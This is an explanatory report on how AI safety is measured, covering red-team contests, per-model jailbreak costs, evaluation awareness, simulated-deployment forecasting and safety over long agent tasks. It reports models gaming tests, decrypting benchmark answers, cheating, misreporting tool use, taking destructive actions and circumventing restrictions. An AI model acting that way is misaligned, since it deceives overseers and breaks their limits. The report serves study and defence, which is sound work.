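Defences that pass a fixed test often fail against attackers who adapt. Developers can train a model to resist the attacks in the test, but an adaptive attacker looks for attacks the training didn't cover. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says the company "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers" because attackers keep adapting.

Public contests show what many adaptive attackers can do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan hosted in March and April 2025, with agents built on 22 models and 44 simulated tasks, such as handling medical records or shopping for a user. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or 3.4%, led to violations. The paper instead calculates rates per user session, which average 12.7%. Every model broke its rules repeatedly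 on every type of behaviour the organisers targeted.

The researchers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. With one attack per behaviour, models broke the rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten, the rate approached 100% for most models. These rates are for attacks already known to work, so they don't measure how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

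Contest counts also depend on who takes part and what the organisers reward. The 2025 contest gave prizes for the number of violations and for speed, which encouraged participants to reuse an attack that worked. OpenAI's o3 was added late, which the researchers warn may have inflated its rate. By then, participants had presumably learned a good deal from attacking the other models.

A falling count of violations could come from better models, fewer capable attackers or both. According to Kahn, Gray Swan's chief executive Matt Fredrikson recalls that participants in the first contest, in September 2024, broke some open models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever participants could usually break them within about a day. Models have become substantially more robust since then. Attacking agents also takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, so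 fewer people are able and willing to do it.

Automated attackers may soon make the number of human testers matter less. Anthropic runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find serious jailbreaks. In February 2026, the company set a goal of building an internal method at least as good as all the bounty's participants combined. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety targets, reports that it succeeded in October. The company compared its automated system with human submissions on 24 pairings of eight questions with three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairings and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

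This is strong evidence that automated search can outdo a large group of people on this task, but Anthropic judged its own comparison and has not yet published how many attempts or how much computing each side used. The 24 pairs reuse the same eight questions, so they are not 24 separate confirmations. The original goal also covered chemical weapons, which the comparison left out.

### Better summaries than a count

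A developer can report how much effort the first violation took. If every attempt had the same 1.4% chance of success, the first success would take 71 attempts on average, and half of all attackers would succeed within 50. Hours and dollars are often more useful units, because readers can compare them with the time and money a real attacker could spend.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit research group FAR.AI measured the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. It built a toolkit that combines known jailbreak techniques and ran it on four models under identical conditions.

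| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all areas tested, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |

A count of violations would have hidden this difference if the team had spent longer on the stronger models. FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The costs apply to a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit, and the group held some attacks back. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

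A campaign that finds nothing still gives a minimum for the effort needed to find a violation, and it can be reported that way, as in the entries for the two strongest models. Suppose five red-teamers attack a model. Three succeed after 2, 5 and 9 hours, and two give up after 40. Averaging only the successes gives about five hours, which makes the model look weaker than it is. The median for all five is nine hours, however long the other two would have needed.

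Violation counts, like most benchmark scores, ignore severity. When Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5, it published an early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a scale modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Forum's scale grades a jailbreak by how much capability the attacker gains, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. On such a scale, a trick that produces one bank message would rank far below a universal jailbreak that a beginner could copy and paste to get help with biological weapons.

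Reporting novelty is useful because many violations can come from one weakness. In the 2025 contest, a single attack template worked on 58% of the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash, with only the harmful task changed. The 62,000 violations therefore came from far fewer than 62,000 separate weaknesses. A developer could group violations by technique and report how many groups were new.

Finally, a developer can report the share of findings it has fixed, and how it checked. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer will act. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes developers who listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timelines and give no guarantee of a fix. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests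 models for many of these companies. A fix should also work against variations of the original attack, since blocking one exact wording would raise the reported share but protect hardly anyone.

### Does a rising count mean a less safe model?

A count of red-team violations can rise because the model has become less safe, but also because testers made more attempts, used better attacks or improved the judge. If Anthropic replaced its bounty with its automated system, it could well find more jailbreaks in the same classifiers.

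To separate the two explanations, a developer can run both the old and the new test on both models. Here are some invented results, in violations per 1,000 attempts:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 80 |
| New model | 10 | 40 |

If the developer had run only the old test on the old model and only the new test on the new one, it would have reported a rise from 20 violations to 40, even though the new model has half as many violations as the old one on either test. If the new model had done worse on both tests, the rise would be a real warning that better testing alone couldn't explain.

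The old test alone could make the new model look safer than it is if the developer had trained the model on that test's attacks. A fairer comparison would use new attacks and put equal effort into attacking each model. Judging a developer by its raw violation count would also give it a reason to test less, because less testing usually finds fewer violations.

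## Does behaviour in a test carry over to real use?

A model that writes fraudulent messages only when asked in Portuguese can pass every test in English. More generally, a rate measured on one set of inputs puts no limit on the rate for another set unless some assumption links the two. In the extreme case Kaur gives, harmful inputs are almost absent from the test but make up nearly all of real use, so a model could show no harm in the test and still cause harm almost every time someone used it.

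One possible link is the assumption that no request is more than *k* times as common in real use as in the test. If the model also treats each request the same way in both settings, then:

*Rate of harm in use ≤ k × rate of harm in the test*

If a model commits no violations on 520 test requests, the upper bound on its violation rate in the test setting is 0.57%, at 95% confidence. If every kind of request is at most *k* times as common in real use as in the test, the bound for real use is *k* times as high. It is 5.7% when *k* is 10. When *k* is 175, it reaches 100%, and the test can't rule out any violation rate. No value of *k* is large enough to cover requests that could never have appeared in the test, such as requests in Portuguese when the whole test is in English.

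### How far benchmarks are from ordinary use

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a measure based on shared words, the average similarity was 0.18 among benchmark prompts and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. On a measure based on meaning, the averages were 0.19 and 0.055.

Some of this gap is unsurprising, because prompts on one subject resemble each other while ordinary queries range from recipes to homework. The comparison also covers only ordinary use. A benchmark of attacks could differ greatly from ordinary queries and still resemble what real attackers send, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this, and considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

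Even when a test covers the right subject, users may word their requests differently from the test. Kaur points to published attacks that put a harmful request in the past tense, another language, a code or a role-play. A model that refuses only the plain version has learned to recognise particular wording. Kaur therefore recommends reporting how consistently a model responds to different versions of the same request, and how much better new kinds of attack work than known ones.

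### The same model in different products

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, distinguish four levels of evidence. The examples here apply them to the fake bank message:

| Level | What the evidence describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Properties that come from training | Whether training taught the model to avoid helping with fraud |
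| Response | Answers to fixed inputs | Whether the model declines to write the message |
| Interaction | Behaviour in an exchange with a user | Whether it asks what the message is for |
| Deployment | The whole system at work, with its rules and oversight | Whether a bank's training tool lets staff send the message to customers |

Most benchmarks provide evidence about individual responses, while buyers and regulators usually want to know how a system will behave once it is deployed. Vishwarupe and colleagues treat behaviour in use as the result of the model, the context in which people use it, and the scaffolding. Scaffolding is everything built around the model, such as its instructions, memory, tools and user interface.

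In one example, two medical products use the same model. When a clinician asks about a drug interaction, the first product passes the question straight to the model and returns its answer. The second requires the model to ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. No test of the model alone could distinguish the two products. Weidener and colleagues found that changing only the instructions can greatly alter a model's refusal rate.

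Vishwarupe and colleagues had two trained coders examine what 16 benchmarks measure. None scored whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by citing evidence or stating uncertainty. Only one gave any credit for the user's control over how the model reaches its answer. This is a gap in the evidence and doesn't show that models do badly on these points. Most of the benchmarks test things like truthfulness, following instructions or general ability, and citations would matter little in a test of fraudulent requests.

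A second study tested whether scaffolding makes a difference, using 180 conversations from three models under four set-ups. These ranged from a plain chatbot to one with instructions to help users check the answers. Coders who did not know which set-up they were reading scored how well the model helped users check its answers, from 0 to 2. The instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under every set-up, and Llama 4 Scout scored highest as a plain chatbot. The study averaged only 15 conversations for each combination of model and set-up, so it could have missed small effects.

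The results for Claude suggest that testing a model alone can't establish how a product will behave. Scaffolding can't be judged separately from the model either, because the instructions that greatly changed Claude's answers had no effect on GPT-4o's. A tester needs results for the combination of model and scaffolding that people will use.

One objection to testing whole products is that they all differ, so models could not be compared. To keep models comparable, Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest testing them all with the same few scaffolds. Companies also track clicks, retention and completed tasks in their own products, but a product can do well on all of these even if its users cannot tell whether its answers are right.

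### The same advice for different users

Advice to fast for a day may be harmless to a healthy adult but dangerous to someone who takes insulin. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) studied such differences by asking GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and personal finance, modelled on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness.

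A judge model rated the same answers twice, once without a profile and once with one, on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe).

| User's vulnerability | Rating without the profile | With the profile, health | With the profile, finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | about 5 | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | about 5 | about 4 | about 5 |
| High | about 5 | about 3 | about 3 |

On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The rating without a profile was roughly right for an average user and slightly too low for the least vulnerable, but it did not reflect most of the risk to the most vulnerable.

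Real users may close only part of the gap by describing their circumstances. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the user to each question and collected new answers. For highly vulnerable users, the rating rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating from a judge without the profile. Choosing the facts that professionals considered most relevant worked no better than choosing those that users said they would probably mention. The two lists were very similar, sharing an average of 4.5 of their top five facts for health and 3.75 for finance.

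The main weakness is the judge, whose ratings Kempermann and colleagues did not check against those of human experts. A model that has read about someone's debts and illnesses may become more cautious in general and give any answer a lower rating. They take some reassurance from finding the same pattern across three models and two subjects, but the same judge produced all the ratings. This leaves the size of the effect uncertain, though its direction is plausible.

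### Results with and without safeguards

Suppose two chatbots, each protected by a classifier, help with 1% of fraudulent requests. Without the classifiers, the first helps with 2% and the second with 60%. The two products look equally safe to a buyer, but someone who gets round the classifier is far more likely to get help from the second.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should publish results from tests both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards show how much harm a model could do if an attacker bypassed its protections or stole it, while tests with safeguards show whether the protections work. A model may also do well with safeguards in place only because it knows too little to be dangerous, in which case the result is little evidence of whether the same safeguards would be enough for a more capable successor.

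Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four older models. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they tested the models' knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough for the models to answer. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
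|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

The last three models look similar on compliance alone. But o1 could reveal more dangerous knowledge if its safeguards failed, so keeping the model itself secure was more important.

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are still one model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A dangerous-capability score for Mythos is therefore a better guide to what the model can do, while Fable's refusal rate better reflects what the public will encounter. Safeguards can also affect ordinary benchmarks. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that, on one index of economically useful tasks, Fable 5's safeguards substituted answers from Claude Opus 4.8 roughly 8% of the time.

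### Models that recognise a test

A test with representative requests can still mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes an example from a capability test. While searching the web for hard-to-find information, the model recognised which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

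An invented example shows how awareness can distort a safety result. Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 10% of the tasks it treats as real and 1% of those it treats as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is:

*0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%*

If the model mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, it takes shortcuts in 9.55% of real tasks, more than three times its rate in the tests. If it took shortcuts equally often whether or not it thought it was being tested, recognising the tests would make no difference. Testers therefore need to know how often a model recognises a test and how much its behaviour changes when it does. A model can also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested, as in the 2026 incidents in which models broke into real systems after testers had told them they were in a simulation.

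To measure whether a model recognises tests, testers can show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test, or count how often it mentions being tested in its written reasoning. If they have access to the model's internal activity, they can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect signs of recognition in that activity.

Each method has its own errors. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that 11.25% of the variance in their measurements came from which model wrote the answers in the real-use transcripts. That choice could change which models appeared most aware of being tested. They also found that a prompt chosen because it worked well on one model could do little better than guessing on another.

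*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models studied. Given a random test prompt and a random real prompt, the best probe for each model would rank the test prompt as more likely to be a test over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the probes may be detecting differences in topic or layout, which a model can represent without treating the prompt as a test.

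Evaluators can count how often statements about being tested appear in a model's written reasoning. Such statements appeared in roughly 9% of Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts in one alignment evaluation, according to Anthropic's system card, as cited in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). Anthropic reports significantly more of them for the later Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models. One outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because mentions of being tested were too frequent for the results to be reliable.

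A high count of written statements that a model is being tested is stronger evidence of awareness than a low count is of its absence, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic says that awareness in Claude Mythos 5 was "not always verbalized". The UK government's AI Security Institute also warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. Counts of written statements may therefore become less informative.

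For its newest models, Anthropic also uses evidence from their internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading that activity examines each transcript from an automated behavioural audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the shares of transcripts with such scores:

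| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

These figures are not comparable with the 9% for Opus 4.7, which counts only written statements. In a post, cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, readers cannot tell how far to adjust the other results. Noticing a test would raise the 43% figure whether the model then took extra care or became reckless.

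A direct way to estimate the effect is to run the same task with and without a statement that it is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

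Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of runs across peralice's wider benchmark, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. Fable 5.2 did cheat on a different task that contained unintended flaws, and peralice suspects the two models are about equally honest outside obvious traps. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The large drop comes from a single task with an unusually blunt hint, so it shows that awareness can strongly affect this model's behaviour, but not how much it does so in a typical test.

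Other research has found smaller effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. The effect evidently differs between models and tests, so it is worth measuring each time.

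### Would a deceptive model's results look different?

A more basic objection from critics of system cards is that a deceptive model could recognise the important tests and behave well in them. Its system card would then look much like that of a trustworthy model, and the company might release it, wrongly believing the testing had been thorough. If both kinds of model are equally likely to produce the published results, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the results, however extensive, provide no evidence about which kind the company has built.

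The objection also applies to models that are not deceptive. Developers test many snapshots of a model during training and use the results to guide further training. If they continue until a snapshot passes, the model they release is certain to have passed, perhaps because it learned to handle those particular cases or because it was lucky. If ten unsafe snapshots each had an independent 30% chance of passing, at least one would pass 97% of the time.

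One reply is that a model has to learn to deceive during training, and would probably slip up while it was still bad at it. Tests of early snapshots and older models can therefore provide evidence that tests of the finished model cannot. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn described a training run in which the rate at which the model stated that it was being tested rose from 2% in an early snapshot to 20.6% in a late one. The early snapshot was easier to test fairly, but it was also less capable and may have had different faults.

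Developers can reduce the selection problem by holding back some tests until training has finished. They also need to use these tests sparingly, because if they train a model further in response to a test result, that test has started to guide the training.

Testers can also make tests more realistic. A simulated company needs ordinary clutter in its files, believable colleagues and useful work for the model to do. Testers should first check whether the model treats the situation as real, since good behaviour in an obvious fiction is weak evidence. These measures weaken the objection but don't fully answer it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

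### Tests built from real conversations

The most realistic source of test material is real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that works in four steps:

1. Take recent conversations from users who allow the company to use their data, and remove identifying details.
2. Delete the old model's last reply and have the new model write one in its place.
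3. Search the new replies for known and unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and calculate how often each occurs.
4. After release, compare these forecasts with the rates in real conversations.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes OpenAI's test of this method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. OpenAI registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance and made those for the three earlier releases afterwards. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurs ten times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The paper reports that when the rate of a behaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method substantially outperformed the alternatives, including OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts and the assumption that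 the old model's rates would continue.

The method can also find faults that testers would be unlikely to think of looking for. It would have exposed "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1 before release. The model sometimes used its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search.

Replayed conversations are hard for a model to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of items from traditional evaluations. The traditional evaluations that OpenAI names are coding benchmarks made mostly of artificial examples, so the contrast with a carefully written safety test might be smaller. Still, the similar rates for real and replayed conversations are strong evidence against part of the critics' objection, because a deceptive model that cannot tell the two apart cannot behave well only in the replay. It could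 still wait for an opportunity that does not occur in past conversations.

Agents are harder to simulate, because a single task can involve hundreds of actions on files and websites that have since changed. Repeating those actions on live systems could also be dangerous. OpenAI used 120,000 of its employees' tasks to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company, with another model imitating the tools' responses. At first, a model that had to tell simulated runs from real ones mistook the simulation for the real run only 11.6% of the time. Once the imitating model could consult the original files and a record of past tool responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, almost exactly what guessing would produce.

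OpenAI presents the method as a complement to red teaming. The method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages, which excludes many of the most serious harms. It also relies on people using the new model much as they used the old one, although a more capable model may attract new uses. In the formula at the start of this section, the method keeps *k* small for common requests but not for requests that nobody has made yet.

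Outside evaluators don't have access to private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether about 100,000 conversations from the public collection WildChat could serve as a substitute. Although these conversations dated from 2023 and 2024, forecasts based on them for recent OpenAI models were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates. When the judge could not see the models' reasoning, which outsiders usually cannot see either, the average error for misalignment grew only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

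The substitute, WildChat, worked badly for misbehaviour by agents, such as misrepresenting completed work or lying about tools. Errors in the six categories of such misbehaviour were about 37 times as large as in the rest. WildChat is mostly short chats, with little of the long, tool-based work in which these faults arise. Sheahan and Carroll call on developers to help build public collections of agents' work and check them against private data.

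### Examining the model's internals

Researchers can also try to remove a model's awareness of a test and see how it behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity during a test, and the model behaved as it did with real users.

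This addresses the critics' objection, because the result no longer depends on the model failing to recognise the test. The trained model served as a positive control, and the method revealed its planted behaviour. But the researchers knew which behaviour they had planted, so they could tell when the adjustment had worked. A developer testing for an unknown fault has no such check. If the model's behaviour stays the same, either it has no hidden fault or the adjustment failed to suppress its awareness of the test.

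Internal evidence can also help explain bad behaviour found in a test. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic found internal signs that the model was aware at the time that it was crossing a line. A violation count would not distinguish such cases from honest mistakes, although the two need different remedies.

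## Does safe behaviour last through long conversations and long tasks?

A model may behave exactly as it did in its tests and still cause harm during a long task, because each step is another chance to break a rule. If each step is safe with probability *s*, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing *n* steps without a violation is *sⁿ*, the same formula as for a clean result on *n* test requests.

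| Safe steps | 50 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | about 0% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 90% |

To have a 95% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation, a model can break a rule in no more than about one step in 19,500.

Steps in a real task are rarely independent, and dependence can raise or lower the share of tasks completed without a violation. Suppose a model breaks a rule in one step in 1,000 on average. If the steps were independent, about 37% of 1,000-step tasks would be free of violations. If all the violations occur in a tenth of the tasks, at a rate of one step in 100, about 90% will be. But if the rate starts at one in 1,000 and rises by another one in 1,000 after every 100 steps, only 0.4% will be, and a test of the first 100 steps would give no warning of the rise.

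### Conversations of 101 messages

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three models with freely downloadable weights against a simulated user who kept pursuing one of two harmful requests, either for specialised medical advice, such as drug doses, or for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the tested model played the user. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

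Depth counts the messages from both sides, so depth 1 is the model's first reply, depth 11 is its sixth and depth 101 is its 51st. Up to depth 11, the researchers had each side write two alternative messages at every turn and followed every branch, repeating this ten times for each model and request. The number of branches doubles at every turn, making this impossible for long conversations, so for depth 101 they ran 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request.

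| Model and request | Safe replies at depth 1 | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The safe-response rate fell by 39 to 57 percentage points over the first six replies and by another 16 to 23 points over the next 45. A six-reply test would therefore have revealed most of the decline and cost much less to run.

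These are percentages of replies. A conversation in which the model gave an unsafe reply at depth 9 and a safe one at depth 101 counts as safe at depth 101. The share of conversations with no unsafe reply can't be higher than the figures in the last column, and it may be much lower.

The study also offers some evidence that earlier turns in a conversation affect the model's replies. Llama Guard classified the simulated user's messages as well as the model's replies, and the share of user messages it labelled safe generally rose. After depth 30 to 40, that share stayed near or above 50% for much of the conversation, while the model's replies kept getting less safe. If the model had responded only to the latest message, its replies should have become safer. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and unsafe answers, which remain in the model's input, make further compliance more likely.

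The decline may have other explanations. A message that looks harmless by itself can still serve a harmful aim, and the classifier may have rated later replies as less safe because of the conversation around them. The experiment also changed the conversation's length, the number of repeated requests and the model's own earlier answers all at once, so we can't tell which of them caused the decline.

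The large number of conversations makes the results precise for these two requests, but two requests are a very small sample of the harmful things people might ask for. The models are small by current standards, and nobody checked the classifier's labels against human judgements. Each model also played the user in its own conversations, so the three models faced different users and the table is not a fair way to rank them. Salmani and Lewis present the study as a proof of concept. It shows that a model's first reply can be a poor guide to its later ones, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

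### Agents that refuse and later fail

For agents, the equivalent question is whether a refusal lasts. Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, put 13 models to work in simulated offices, shops and other workplaces, where an action such as sharing a file has lasting effects. The runs averaged 14.7 turns. Among other measures, they calculated:

*Post-refusal failure rate = runs in which a violation follows an initial refusal ÷ runs with an initial refusal*

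| Model | Runs with an initial refusal | Runs with a refusal, then a violation | Post-refusal failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 4% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 15% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36% | 17% | 47% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 20% | 12% | 60% |

Based on first responses, GPT-4o's refusal rate in these runs would be 57%, but more than a quarter of those refusals did not last.

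The smallest figures call for caution because some conflict with others in the paper. In the table, GPT-5.6 Sol refuses and then breaks a rule in 4% of adversarial runs, but elsewhere the paper reports violations of any kind in only 2% of the model's adversarial runs. The figures for three other strong models conflict in the same way. The discrepancies are at most two percentage points, too small to explain the gap between the strongest and weakest models.

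Asif and colleagues also repeated each set-up ten times. GPT-5.6 Sol broke a rule in 3% of set-ups on a single run and in 11% at least once in ten runs. The second figure would have been 26% if failures had been independent and equally likely in every set-up. The failures were therefore concentrated in particular set-ups, and developers can look for what those set-ups have in common.

Testers need to examine an agent's whole run to find safety violations. When Asif and colleagues judged only the final response, they missed 22% of the runs with violations. An agent can end with a cautious message after sharing a confidential file.

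### Four turns compared with ten

Running the same scenarios with a shorter and a longer limit measures the effect of length more directly. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) did this with 180 scenarios and five models. A judge model decided whether each run was unsafe.

| Type of scenario | Unsafe runs, up to 4 turns | Unsafe runs, up to 10 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon instability | 22 of 35 (62.9%) | 28 of 35 (80.0%) |
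| Objective drift | 22 of 35 (62.9%) | 22 of 35 (62.9%) |
| Fourteen other types | 34 of 110 (30.9%) | 39 of 110 (35.5%) |
| All | 78 of 180 (43.3%) | 89 of 180 (49.4%) |

Long-horizon instability means an agent becomes unreliable as errors build up over many steps. Objective drift means it gradually abandons its original goal. Here, the extra turns made no difference to the total.

The overall increase is modest. The published significance test implies that 17 scenarios changed from safe to unsafe and six changed from unsafe to safe, so some of the changes were chance. For long-horizon instability, all six scenarios that changed went from safe to unsafe. But six is a small number, especially since human annotators agreed with the judge model only 78.1% of the time in a separate check.

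Short tests are still useful. Jia and colleagues examined 170 unsafe runs from their main, four-turn experiment and found that the first unsafe behaviour occurred within two turns in 93 of them.

The two agent benchmarks give sharply different results for some models. In BLINDSPOT, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke a rule in 41% of adversarial runs and Llama 3.3 70B in 7%. In ForesightSafety-SAGE, fewer than 10% of Haiku's runs were unsafe, compared with more than 80% of Llama's. The benchmarks use different scenarios, simulated users and judging methods, any of which could contribute to the reversal. A buyer should therefore be wary of choosing a model for long tasks based on one such benchmark.

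### Different behaviours under pressure

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on a wider range of behaviour, using 904 conversational scenarios. Many scenarios put the model under growing pressure over several turns. A judge model scored each conversation from 1 to 5, and 4 or higher counted as a pass. Pass rates ranged from 42.8% for Mistral Large 3 to 90.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

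The models averaged 4.65 on tests of harmful content, and most scored close to the maximum. They averaged 3.12 on tests of long-horizon sabotage, where the best and worst models were more than 3.6 points apart. A developer that reported only the harmful-content result would leave out this difference.

The sabotage scenarios may be harder, so the lower average does not show that behaviour deteriorates over time. Petrova and Burden do not report results by turn. In many scenarios, a referee model also determines whether the conversation continues, for example only if the tested model has already shown some weakness. Poor behaviour can therefore make a conversation longer, as well as result from its length.

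Among the 24 models tested, those that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others. A single statistical factor accounted for 60% of the variation across 37 behaviours. This suggests that shorter tests can help somewhat in predicting the results of longer ones. However, 24 models are too few to establish the pattern firmly, and the factor was also correlated with general capability (0.72).

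### Losing competence and losing safety

Agents can also get worse at their work during a long task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine older models on artificial tasks whose results a program could check exactly. In one task, an agent had to follow a hidden chain, using a tool to find each link. Seven models succeeded every time when the chain had two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time when it had 16.

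In long task runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, and the models rarely recovered from an error. Shortening the text the models had to read made the decline steeper, so the amount of text was probably not the main cause.

None of these errors was a safety violation. Suppose the inbox agent from the earlier example has instructions to delete newsletters but leave the archive alone. If it loses its place and deletes only half the newsletters, it has become less competent. If it forgets the instruction about the archive and empties it, the loss of competence has also made it less safe. If it remembers that instruction and empties the archive anyway, something other than forgetting caused the failure. A test that records only whether the task succeeded would not distinguish these cases.

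OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports two problems with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's models remembered instructions less well on long runs, though training for this ability helped the new model stay aligned for longer. The new model was also more persistent than its predecessors, which usually stopped when they met a restriction. It often kept trying, sometimes in ways that broke the rules. Greater competence can therefore give an agent opportunities for violations that a weaker agent would never have.

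OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed these failures, which appeared during limited use inside the company. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that checks the whole run and can stop it. Monitoring single actions had not been enough, because each step could look acceptable even when the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported in July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

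### OpenAI's measurements of long conversations

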